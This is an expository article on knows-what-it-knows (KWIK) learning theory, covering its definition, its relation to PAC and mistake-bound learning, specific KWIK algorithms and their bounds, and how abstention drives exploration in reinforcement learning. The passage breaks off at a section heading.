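# Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning: when a learner can provably recognize its own ignorance

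## What it means for a learner to know what it knows

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in machine learning theory for algorithms that may decline to answer. On each input, a KWIK learner either predicts accurately or says "I don't know". It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, even if an adversary picks the inputs. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework to isolate what several reinforcement-learning algorithms had in common, which was that they explored efficiently because they kept track of what they had already learned accurately about their environment. The framework itself concerns prediction and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

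### Hypotheses and what the data leave open

In supervised learning, a learner sees inputs paired with correct outputs (labels) and has to predict the outputs for further inputs. The data alone never determine the output for an unseen input, because for any possible output, some function fits the data and gives that output. So the learner has to assume that only certain functions could be the true one. The set of these functions is its hypothesis class, and each member is a hypothesis.

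Suppose a cold-store alarm sounds at or above a threshold temperature, and the learner knows only that the threshold is a whole number of degrees from 1 to 10. The hypothesis class has ten members, one for each possible threshold. If the learner has observed silence at 3 degrees and noise at 7, the silence rules out thresholds 1 to 3 and the noise rules out 8 to 10. The hypotheses that agree with everything observed so far, here thresholds 4, 5, 6 and 7, make up the version space. At 9 degrees all four predict noise. At 5 degrees two predict noise and two predict silence, and the data don't favour either prediction.

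In KWIK learning, a learner "knows" the output for an input when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same output there, at least in the simplest case, where observations carry no noise. This doesn't depend on confidence in the everyday sense. A learner can also know single outputs long before it knows the function, as when it knows the answer for 9 degrees but not yet the threshold.

All this depends on the true function being in the hypothesis class, an assumption called realizability. If a fault silences the alarm above 8 degrees, the four surviving hypotheses still predict noise at 9, and the learner gives a wrong answer with no warning. Li and colleagues assume realizability and leave the case where it fails as an open problem, which a later section discusses.

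### Learners that choose their own data

A learner often gets its data by acting rather than from a fixed set of examples. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

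Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards beforehand.

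The difficulty is that the agent's policy determines its data. An agent that never enters a state gets no examples from it, and it may be staying out because it falsely believes the state is bad.

### The navigation example

Li and colleagues illustrate the trap with a small graph. An agent repeatedly travels from a source to a sink, choosing one of three routes each time. In MDP terms, nodes are states, edges are actions, and costs are negative rewards. Each edge has a binary vector of length three, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0]. The agent knows the graph and all the edge vectors but not w, and it observes the cost of each edge it crosses.

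Every route includes four edges with the vector [1,1,1], which cost 3 each and so 12 together. The routes differ in the rest:

| Route | Remaining edges | True total cost | Cost if the weights were [1,1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0,0,1] and [0,0,1] | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1,0,0] | 12 + 1 = 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] | 12 + 2 + 0 = 14 | 14 |

(One sentence of the paper puts the bottom route at 15, and a later passage derives 14. The edge vectors give 14. Nothing in the argument hangs on the difference.)

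The first example is an agent that fits weights by least squares, which minimizes the squared prediction errors. With no data yet, it assumes that all edges cost the same and takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It observes four times that [1,1,1] costs 3 and once that [1,0,0] costs 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit these data perfectly, since any vector of the form [1, 2 − s, s] does. The paper takes the weights [1,1,1] (s = 1) as a natural choice, and least-squares software also returns them if it breaks ties in favour of the shortest vector. With those weights, the agent estimates a cost of 14 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. It takes the middle route again, observes exactly the costs it predicted, and so has no reason to revise its weights. It therefore keeps taking a route that costs 13 when another costs 12.

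Another agent could work out, for each edge, whether the observed costs determine that edge's cost. The vector [0,1,1] equals [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and [0,0,0] must cost nothing. The agent therefore knows that the bottom route costs 14 and can dismiss it without trying it. But the vector [0,0,1] is linearly independent of the observed ones, so the data don't determine its cost, s, which is the only unknown. The top route costs 12 + 2s, which is less than the middle route if s is below 1/2 and more if s is above 1/2. Because the agent can check for linear independence, it can recognize that it doesn't have enough data to tell which of these two routes is better.

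What the agent does next is a separate choice. In the example, it provisionally assumes that the undetermined edges have a cost of 0, so it tries the top route in the second episode. It observes a cost of 0, solves for all three weights, and takes the top route from then on. In general, in each episode such an agent either takes an optimal route or crosses an edge whose vector is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. Since at most d vectors with d components can be linearly independent, the agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times. In the example, d = 3 and this happens once. An agent using the same linear algebra could instead avoid every route with an undetermined edge. It would then incur a cost of 13 in every episode, like the least-squares agent, but it would know that a better route might exist.

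### The protocol

The KWIK framework extends the approach in this example from linear costs to arbitrary hypothesis classes. Both the learner and its environment know the hypothesis class and two numbers, ε and δ. A run goes as follows.

1. The environment picks the true function from the hypothesis class, adversarially if it likes, and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input, again adversarially if it likes, and shows it to the learner.
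3. The learner answers with a prediction or with ⊥, the symbol for "I don't know".
4. If the learner answered ⊥, it sees an observation of the true output. If it made a prediction, it sees nothing.
5. The run continues from step 2 with the next input.

The observation in step 4 may be the true output or a noisy version of it. A noisy observation may be the true output plus a random error that averages to zero, or it may be a 1 or 0, where the learner has to predict the probability of a 1. For example, a learner that has to predict the bias of a coin observes only single flips. One flip gives little information about the bias, so the learner may have to answer ⊥ many times on the same input.

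Because of step 4, the learner gets no feedback on the inputs it answers. Nothing in the protocol corrects a wrong answer, so the learner can repeat it for the rest of the run. It therefore cannot learn by trial and error, and must have grounds for an answer before giving it.

### The definition

In the longer journal version of 2011, Li, Littman and Walsh, now joined by Alexander Strehl, split the definition into two requirements. A hypothesis class is KWIK-learnable if there is an algorithm that, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, meets both of them with probability at least 1 − δ over a whole run:

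- **Accuracy.** If the true function is in the hypothesis class, every prediction other than ⊥ is within ε of the true output.
- **Sample complexity.** The total number of ⊥ answers stays below a bound that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and a measure of the size of the hypothesis class.

That second number is the KWIK bound. Either requirement is trivial without the other, because a learner can avoid ever being inaccurate by always answering ⊥, or avoid ever answering ⊥ by always guessing.

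The tolerance ε matters when outputs are real numbers. With ε = 0.05, a learner may estimate a coin's bias as 0.62 when it is 0.60. For yes-or-no outputs, coded as 1 and 0, any ε below 1 requires the answer to be correct.

The failure probability δ allows for unlucky observations. A fair coin can come up heads twenty times in a row, and no learner can rule out being misled by such a streak. If the observations are noiseless and the learner doesn't randomize, δ can be zero.

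The KWIK requirement is demanding because it applies to the whole run. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and δ limits the probability of failure. A predictor that errs independently with probability 1% on each input has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no errors over a thousand inputs. By contrast, a KWIK learner with δ = 0.01 has at least a 99% chance of never making an inaccurate prediction, however long the run lasts.

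The definition doesn't limit when the learner can answer ⊥. An environment can present familiar inputs for a million steps and then an unfamiliar one, which the learner has to recognize as unfamiliar when it arrives. In the cold-store example, no number of readings at 2 and 9 degrees would teach the learner anything about 5 degrees, so it would still answer ⊥ when a reading of 5 came.

### How this differs from PAC and mistake-bound learning

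KWIK learning draws mostly on two older models of learning. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, inputs come at random from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. The learner gets a batch of labelled examples and no labels after that. With probability at least 1 − δ, its predictions must be right on all but a fraction ε of further inputs *from the same distribution*. Here ε is the share of inputs that the learner may get wrong, whereas in KWIK learning it is the margin of error allowed on every answer. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, justify PAC's leniency by arguing that nature may contain extremely bizarre examples of very low probability, and that it would be unreasonable to insist that the learner classify those correctly.

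PAC's leniency is harmless as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source, but not when the learner's own decisions change that source. The least-squares agent in the navigation example meets the PAC standard because its data come from the middle route, and its error on that route's edges is zero. It goes wrong when it applies the fitted weights to the top route, where it has no data and the PAC guarantee doesn't apply.

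Mistake-bound learning, from work by Nick Littlestone in 1987, makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs. An adversary may pick the inputs, the learner must answer every time, and it sees the correct label whenever it has made a mistake. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes. It is strong in that it holds for any sequence of inputs, including sequences that depend on the learner's earlier answers.

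| Model | Who picks the inputs | When labels arrive | Which errors are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed, unknown distribution | In an initial batch, then never | Wrong answers on a fraction ε of further inputs |
| Mistake-bound | Possibly an adversary | After each mistake | A limited number of wrong answers, at any time |
| KWIK | Possibly an adversary | After each ⊥ | No answer off by more than ε; a limited number of ⊥ answers |

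A mistake-bound learner has no indication of which of its predictions will be mistakes. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens for exactly one of its 1,048,576 settings. A learner that always predicts "stays shut" makes at most one mistake, which is about the best possible bound. But until it makes that mistake, it cannot tell whether the mistake is one step away or a million, and the bound gives it no reason to hesitate at any particular setting. More generally, a learner with a bound of M mistakes can be sure it will make no more only after it has made all M. Until then, more mistakes may or may not come, and an adversary can delay them indefinitely. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes such an algorithm as one that "blithely predicts" without having to consider its confidence.

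A KWIK learner facing the same lock has to answer ⊥ on every setting it hasn't seen, until it finds the one that opens the lock or has eliminated all the others. That can take 1,048,575 ⊥ answers, so a learner that has to know when it is right can give exponentially more ⊥ answers than the number of mistakes made by one that only has to be right nearly all the time.

Li and colleagues note that any KWIK learner can easily be turned into a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by having it guess whenever it would have answered ⊥. In the noise-free case, the learner finds out the correct label whether or not its guess is right, so it gets the same information it would have got by answering ⊥. Any mistake-bound learner can in turn be used to build a PAC learner for the same class. Neither conversion works in reverse for every class, which makes KWIK learning the most demanding of the three.

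*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) presents a model in which a learner may make a limited number of mistakes and give a limited number of ⊥ answers. The model is the same as mistake-bound learning if no ⊥ answers are allowed, and the same as KWIK learning if no mistakes are allowed.

Researchers had let learners decline to answer before 2008, but they usually demanded less of the answers learners did give. In selective sampling, for example, a learner requests labels with a probability that changes over time, and the theory bounds the *expected* number of mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that these algorithms don't work unmodified as KWIK learners, because a KWIK learner must, with high probability, never make a mistake. "Sleeping experts" may also answer ⊥ on some inputs, but they needn't learn anything from the inputs they skip.

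### Where the idea came from

KWIK's closest predecessor is twenty years older. Rivest and Sloan wanted to teach a learner complicated Boolean concepts (yes-or-no rules built from "and", "or" and "not"). Such concepts are too hard to learn from examples all at once, so they broke them into simple subconcepts and taught one per lesson. Their running example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, with subconcepts such as "my child or my parent". The learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner *reliable* if the program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". A learner whose program always outputs "I don't know" is reliable too, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

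For each subconcept, the learner keeps a version space, which is a list of all the candidate formulas that fit the examples so far. The true formula is on the list, so wherever all the candidates agree, they are right, and wherever they disagree, the learner doesn't know. It needs this information during the lessons as well as afterwards. Later subconcepts build on earlier ones, and an example in which an earlier subconcept's value is in doubt could mislead the learner about a later one, so the learner throws such examples away.

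*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) treats "reliable learning" as another name for the KWIK requirement. That's fair as far as the answers go, but the two limit "I don't know" differently. Rivest and Sloan assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, and they limit the share of that distribution on which their program can say "I don't know". If the distribution changes, the program still never gives a wrong answer, but it may say "I don't know" every time. A KWIK bound limits the number of times the learner says "I don't know" on any sequence of inputs. The learner can meet this bound because it keeps receiving a label each time it says so.

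KWIK learning also has a practical origin in reinforcement learning. By the early 2000s, several algorithms had proofs that they would behave nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. The best known is R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. These algorithms sorted what they had estimated into "known" (enough data for an accurate estimate) and "unknown", and steered the agent towards the unknown. Each had its own proof for its own type of environment. Li and colleagues, then all at Rutgers University, asked what a learning algorithm needs to do this sorting in *any* such explorer. It has to be accurate on inputs that depend on what the explorer has learned so far, so a guarantee for a fixed distribution isn't enough. It also has to show the explorer where to look, which a mistake bound doesn't ensure. The 2008 paper defined KWIK learning, catalogued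 learnable classes and posed four open problems, and the 2011 article added demonstrations in reinforcement learning.

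## How KWIK algorithms decide between answering and saying "I don't know"

A KWIK learner needs a way to predict outputs and a test that decides, for each input, whether it gives its prediction or answers ⊥. To prove a KWIK bound, one must show that predictions that pass the test are accurate and that only a limited number of inputs can fail it. The number of failures is limited because each ⊥ brings an observation that uses up part of a limited quantity, and once that quantity is used up, the learner has no more reason to answer ⊥. The algorithms differ in what this quantity is.

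### Finite problems without noise

The crudest test is whether the learner has seen exactly this input before. The memorization algorithm keeps a table of inputs and their outputs. If an input is in the table, the algorithm returns the stored output, which is exactly right when there is no noise. Otherwise, it answers ⊥ and stores the output it then observes. It answers ⊥ at most once per input, so its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. The algorithm ignores the hypothesis class, so it works for any class but never generalizes to new inputs.

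The enumeration algorithm does use the hypothesis class. As in the cold-store example, it answers only if all the hypotheses in the version space, which include the true one, predict the same output. If they disagree, it answers ⊥, sees the output, and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Because they disagreed, this removes at least one. The version space starts with |H| members and always contains the true function, so the algorithm can answer ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

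Li and colleagues compare these two algorithms on a bar with n regular patrons. One patron is an instigator, whose presence starts a fight, and another is a peacemaker, whose presence prevents it. The learner sees which patrons are in the bar and has to predict whether a fight will break out, without knowing who has which role. With 10 patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorization may need 1,024 ⊥ answers. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89. (The 2008 paper gives the bound as n(n − 1), which would be 90, but its own result for enumeration makes it one less.)

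Suppose that five of the ten patrons are in the bar on the first night. A fight breaks out if the instigator is present and the peacemaker is absent, which is true in 25 of the 90 assignments. The other 65 predict no fight, so the learner answers ⊥. If a fight breaks out, 25 assignments remain, and if not, 65 do. Even without data, the learner can predict no fight when the bar is empty or full, because all 90 assignments agree that an empty bar has no instigator and a full one includes the peacemaker.

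In this problem the learner never returns ⊥ 89 times. With k patrons present, k(10 − k) assignments predict a fight. That number is at least nine unless the bar is empty or full, so the first ⊥ rules out at least nine assignments. The bound of |H| − 1 allows for the worst case, in which each observation eliminates only one hypothesis, as with the 20-switch lock. A later section explains when a learner can do better.

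Enumeration isn't always the better choice. If the class contains every yes-or-no function on 10 inputs, it has 1,024 members, but memorization needs only 10 ⊥ answers. Enumeration also has to evaluate every surviving hypothesis on every input, which is impractical for large classes even where the KWIK bound is acceptable. It does have a small advantage when realizability fails, because the version space may become empty, which shows that the true function was never in the class. However, the learner may have given wrong answers by then.

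### Infinite classes without noise

A class with infinitely many hypotheses can still have a small KWIK bound if each observation eliminates enough of them. Li and colleagues give the example of an unknown point c in the plane, where the learner must predict the distance from each input point to c. After one ⊥, the learner knows that c lies on a circle around the first input. A second ⊥ gives it another circle, and the two generally cross at two points, one of which is c. These candidates are mirror images across the line through the two inputs, so any further input on that line is equally far from both, and the learner can predict the distance correctly without knowing which is c. If an input is off the line, the learner answers ⊥ a third time, and the third circle identifies c. The KWIK bound is therefore 3, or d + 1 in d dimensions, even if an adversary presents a million points on the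 line before the first one off it.

For linear functions f(x) = w · x with n unknown weights, the learner uses the test from the navigation example. It stores each input on which it answered ⊥, along with the output. Given a new input x, it checks whether x is a linear combination of the stored inputs, x = a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ. If it is, then w · x = a₁(w · x₁) + … + aₘ(w · xₘ), which the learner can compute from the stored outputs. Otherwise, it answers ⊥. The stored inputs are therefore always linearly independent, so there are at most n of them, and the KWIK bound is n.

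### Coins and dice

When observations are noisy, one is not enough to determine the answer, so the learner has to average several. Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to adapt a noise-free KWIK learner to handle noise, so each noisy problem has needed its own analysis.

The simplest is a coin that comes up heads with unknown probability p. The learner answers ⊥ for the first T flips and from then on always gives the proportion of heads among them. To choose T, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the average of T independent observations between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Tε²). That probability has to be at most δ. Solving for T gives

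T ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ),

and the KWIK bound is this number, rounded up. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the factor 1/(2ε²) is 200 and ln(2/δ) is about 5.298, so the learner needs 1,060 flips. If it could observe p directly, it would need one observation.

Improving accuracy takes many more flips than improving confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number of flips to 4,239, whereas dividing δ by ten, to 0.001, raises it only to 1,521. The length of the run doesn't affect these numbers, because the learner settles on one estimate and never changes it, so it has only one chance to get a bad estimate.

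For a die with n faces, the learner estimates the probability of each face in the same way. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* lists a KWIK bound of order (n/ε²) ln(n/δ). The extra factor of n outside the logarithm appears if ε limits the total error over all faces. After T rolls, the estimate for a face with probability p is typically off by about √(p/T), and these errors can add up to √(n/T) over n faces. Keeping that sum below ε takes on the order of n/ε² rolls. The logarithm contains n because the allowed failure probability δ is split equally among the faces, so each gets δ/n.

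### Linear functions with noise

Linear independence is a poor test when observations are noisy. Suppose the learner has stored the input (1, 0) and another that points almost the same way, with a second component of 0.01. These are linearly independent, so (0, 1) is a combination of them, but the coefficients are about 100 and −100. If each observed output is off by 0.01, the prediction can be off by about 2. The learner therefore has to check how large the coefficients are as well as whether they exist.

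Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman solved this problem in 2008 with a learner that computes two measures of uncertainty for each input. They assumed that the inputs and the true weight vector w have length at most 1. The learner first finds n perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X is the matrix whose rows are the stored inputs. Each direction's eigenvalue is the sum of the stored inputs' squared components along it, so it measures how much data the learner has in that direction. The learner treats directions with an eigenvalue of at least 1 as covered.

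- The vector **u** contains the components of the new input x along the directions that aren't covered. Its length ‖u‖ is the size of the part of x about which the learner has little or no data.
- The vector **q** contains one coefficient for each stored input. With these coefficients, the stored inputs combine to give the covered part of x. If many stored inputs share the work, each coefficient is small and so is the length ‖q‖, which means that the noise largely averages out.

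If the learner has stored 100 copies of (1, 0), it can reproduce (1, 0) by giving each copy a coefficient of 0.01. Then ‖q‖ = √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1 and ‖u‖ = 0. The input (0, 1) has no component in the direction the stored copies cover, so ‖q‖ = 0 and ‖u‖ = 1. A learner that checked only q would treat this input as safe.

A short lemma turns these lengths into an error bound. Let ŵ be the weight vector, again of length at most 1, that fits the stored data best by least squares. Since x is the combination of stored inputs given by q plus a remainder of length ‖u‖, the prediction error (ŵ − w) · x splits in the same way. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, then gives

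|ŵ · x − w · x| ≤ ‖q‖ · Δ + 2‖u‖.

Here Δ is the square root of the summed squared differences between ŵ's predictions and the true, noise-free outputs on the stored inputs. The factor of 2 appears because ŵ and w each have length at most 1, so they can differ by at most 2. The learner answers if ‖q‖ and ‖u‖ are both below their thresholds, and otherwise outputs ⊥. A threshold of ε/4 for ‖u‖ limits the second term to ε/2. The learner can't compute Δ because w is unknown, but Δ can be proved to be small enough, with high probability, that a suitable threshold on ‖q‖ limits the first term to ε/2 too.

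The resulting KWIK bound is of order n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Noise makes the bound much larger: with n = 10 and ε = 0.1, n³/ε⁴ is ten million, compared with 10 for the noise-free learner.

In a 2009 conference paper, *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2012) replaced the two measures with one, which makes it easier to see why the ⊥ answers run out. Their learner adds n made-up observations to its data, one along each coordinate axis, all with output 0. This gives every direction some data, so the matrix Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹ always exists. The learner answers if ‖Qx‖ is below a threshold α. Its error then has one part from noise and another from the made-up zeros, and both are small when ‖Qx‖ is small.

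The trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries, limits how often the learner can answer ⊥. It starts at n and stays positive. Each time the learner answers ⊥ and adds the new input to X, the trace falls by at least α²/2, so the learner can do this fewer than 2n/α² times.

Walsh and colleagues chose α roughly proportional to ε², which gave a bound of order n/ε⁴, better than Strehl and Littman's by a factor of about n². But their proof doesn't hold under the KWIK protocol. It limits the number of answers that could be wrong by having the learner also update Q on the inputs it answers, which requires outputs that the protocol doesn't reveal. Without those updates, an environment that chooses inputs after observing the noise can keep presenting them in the direction where the accumulated noise is worst. To guard against this in every direction, the learner needs a threshold smaller by a factor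 of about n, which raises 2n/α² to order n³/ε⁴. A refined analysis gave a bound similar to Strehl and Littman's. The newer learner is still faster, since it needs about n² operations per step, while the older one needs more as the run gets longer.

### Inputs that can't react to the noise

The learner needs many of those ⊥s because the environment can choose inputs in response to what the learner does. *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) studies nearly the same problem, but the environment fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance, though the sequence can still be arbitrary. Labels are +1 or −1, and the learner has to estimate the expected label, a linear function of the input, to within ε. It can request the label on any step, which corresponds to answering ⊥.

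The learner bounds the error from regularization and the error from noise separately, and it requests the label if the two bounds sum to more than ε. Because the inputs can't depend on the noise, the noise bound has to hold only for the input that arrives at each step, not for every direction. The learner allows a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) at step t, and these probabilities sum to at most δ over any number of steps.

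With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate made without a request is accurate to within ε, and the number of requests over T steps is of order n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 requests instead of ten million. However, one of the logarithmic factors contains T, so the number of requests can keep growing slowly throughout the run, whereas a KWIK bound is fixed. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover inputs chosen on the basis of noisy observations, which is how an agent that explores chooses its next input.

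Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that no learner can succeed with substantially fewer than n/ε² requests. Their lower bound holds even for sequences fixed in advance, so it also applies to KWIK learners, whose task is harder. In an experiment with 10,000 random inputs on a circle, the learner's largest error stayed below ε, as the theorem predicts. The error was far below ε and hardly changed with it, which suggests that the test was much stricter than necessary, at least for random inputs.

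Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, also let the environment react to the learner. Their learner computes a bound θ on its own error and requests a label only if its estimate is within θ of zero, where it can't be sure of the sign. On inputs whose expected label isn't close to zero, it makes on the order of n²/ε² requests, ignoring factors logarithmic in T. This isn't KWIK learning, because an estimate can have the right sign and still be off by more than ε. But the error bound holds whatever the estimate is. If the learner instead requested a label whenever θ exceeded ε, the same lemmas would guarantee that every answer was accurate to within ε, and the number of requests would still be on the order of n²/ε². So n³/ε⁴ probably overstates how many requests noisy linear regression needs, at least when the run is short enough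 that the logarithmic factors aren't large.

### Gaussian processes

Many functions aren't linear in their inputs, and a Gaussian process can model them. It is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related, and closer inputs usually have more strongly related outputs. Given some observations, the Gaussian process yields a mean for the output at every input, which serves as the prediction, and a variance, which measures the uncertainty.

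If the variance at some input is 1 before any data arrive, and the noise also has variance 1, then nine observations at that input reduce the variance there to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Observations at nearby inputs reduce it less, and distant ones hardly affect it. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) defines a score as the share of the original variance that the data have removed, which here is 0.9. A score near 0 means that the data have barely reduced the learner's uncertainty about that input.

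A KWIK learner can answer with the mean where the variance is low and return ⊥ elsewhere. Grande, Walsh and How (2014) prove that Gaussian processes are KWIK-learnable in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Jung and Stone (2012) had already used Gaussian processes to guide exploration in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*, but Grande and colleagues were the first to prove that such a method explores efficiently.

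The Gaussian process test is closely related to the one for linear regression. With the simplest kernel, the dot product of the two inputs, and noise of variance 1, the variance at x is exactly xᵀQx, where Q is the matrix that Walsh and colleagues use. In both cases the uncertainty depends on the inputs the learner has seen, not on the outputs. With a fixed kernel, a surprising output changes the mean but affects the variance no differently from an expected one. The test therefore can't detect a kernel that is wrong for the problem, such as one that assumes a smooth function when the true one has a jump.

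### Combining learners

Li and colleagues also give rules for building KWIK learners from simpler ones. Below, k is the number of component learners and Bᵢ(ε, δ) is the KWIK bound of the i-th.

An **input-partition** learner handles inputs that fall into k separate groups by assigning a component to each group and passing on whatever that component answers. Each component runs with failure probability δ/k, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The KWIK bound is the sum of the components' bounds, Bᵢ(ε, δ/k). For ten coins with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each coin needs 1,521 flips, for a total of 15,210. An agent can learn the transition probabilities of an MDP this way, with a coin for each combination of state, action and next state.

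The **cross-product** algorithm applies when each input has k parts and the learner has to predict an output for every part, as when it monitors several machines at once. It runs one component learner per part and answers ⊥ if any of them does. Every ⊥ comes from at least one component learner, so the bound is again the sum of the Bᵢ(ε, δ/k).

**Union.** Here the components all predict the same output but assume different hypothesis classes, and the learner knows only that the true function is in one of those classes. In the noise-free case, it answers if every component gives a prediction and they all agree. The answer is right because one of the components has the right class. Otherwise it answers ⊥, passes the observed output to the components that answered ⊥, and removes any that predicted wrongly. The components can cause at most B₁ + … + Bₖ of these ⊥ answers by giving ⊥ themselves.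 Every other ⊥ comes from a disagreement, which removes at least one component, and the right one always stays. The KWIK bound is therefore (k − 1) + B₁ + … + Bₖ. (The 2008 paper prints 1 − k in the formula, but its proof gives k − 1.)

Suppose the true function is either the distance to an unknown point on the number line, f(x) = |x − c|, or a straight line, f(x) = mx + b. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. Li and colleagues work through this sequence:

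| Input | Distance learner | Line learner | Combined answer | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | ⊥ | 3 |

After the first two observations, the distance learner has determined that c = 4, the only point at distance 2 from 2 and distance 4 from 8. The line learner has determined that m = 1/3 and b = 4/3. Each is correct if the target function belongs to its class, and the data so far fit both. At x = 1 they disagree, so the combined learner answers ⊥ and observes 3, which rules out the line learner. The combined learner has now answered ⊥ three times, out of the five the bound allows, and can answer every input from then on.

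The line learner in this example received data from a function outside its class. The combined learner caught its wrong prediction, but the line learner could also have done damage by answering ⊥ forever. The 2008 formal definition rules this out by requiring the limit on ⊥ answers to hold even when the true function isn't in the class. Enumeration is the special case of the union rule in which each component class contains a single function. Such components never need to answer ⊥, so the bound reduces to k − 1.

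The **noisy union** algorithm predicts the probability of a 1 when the observations are only 1s and 0s, so one observation can't show that a component is wrong. With two components, the learner runs each at a stricter accuracy of ε/4. If their predictions differ by at most ε, it answers with the average. The average is at most ε/2 from the prediction of the right component, which is within ε/4 of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 3ε/4. If the predictions differ by more than ε, the learner answers ⊥ ("I don't know") and adds each component's squared error to a running total.

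For instance, if one component predicts 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the true probability is 0.9, their squared errors average 0.09 and 0.25. A single observation of 0 would favour the wrong component, but over many observations the wrong component's total error grows faster. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) disagreements are enough to drop the component with the larger total. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 18,250 ⊥ answers to choose between two candidates, while the noise-free rule needs one.

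For k components, the learner compares them in pairs. A careful version runs each component with accuracy ε/4 and failure probability δ/(k + 1). It answers ⊥ ("I don't know") on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) times, in addition to the components' own ⊥ answers.

These rules can be stacked because each one produces another KWIK learner. Li and colleagues describe a four-level learner for environments whose state consists of several variables, where the agent doesn't know which variables influence which. At the bottom, coin learners estimate individual probabilities. Above them, an input partition keeps different conditions separate, and a cross product combines the predictions for the variables. At the top, a noisy union selects among the possible patterns of influence.

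## How "I don't know" drives exploration in reinforcement learning

Exploring at random can be extremely slow. An example is a corridor with 20 positions and two buttons at each. One button moves the agent a step forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that presses buttons at random needs 20 correct presses in a row, which takes 2,097,150 presses on average. An agent that remembers which buttons it has tried can head for the nearest untried one. There are 40 buttons, and reaching each takes at most about 20 presses, so the agent tries them all within roughly 800 presses.

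Random exploration isn't always this bad. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) studies when it is enough, using the covering length, which is roughly the number of steps an exploration policy needs to try every action in every state. If the covering length is polynomial in the size of the problem, an agent can explore randomly first, learn from what it saw, and then act greedily. In the corridor, the covering length of a random walk is exponential, so the agent has to keep track of what it doesn't know. With 40 buttons, it can use a table of the ones it has tried. KWIK learners keep track of what is unknown in environments where the agent can't try everything and has to generalize.

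### Counting the steps on which an agent does badly

To say that an agent explores efficiently, one needs a measure of how much its ignorance costs. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the one that this line of work uses. Let V\*(s) be the expected discounted reward of an optimal policy from state s, and let V^A(s) be the expected discounted reward of what the algorithm will actually do from then on, including any further exploring. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps t at which

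V^A(s_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, no policy's expected discounted return can exceed V_max = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If ε = 0.1, a step counts as a mistake when the agent's expected discounted return from the current state is more than 0.1 below the best achievable from that state.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) points out that the definition doesn't restrict when the bad steps come or how bad they are. An agent may act well for a million steps and then badly for a hundred, just as a KWIK learner may answer ⊥ late in a run. The comparison also starts from the agent's current state, so being trapped in a bad state adds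 nothing to the count.

### The algorithms behind the framework

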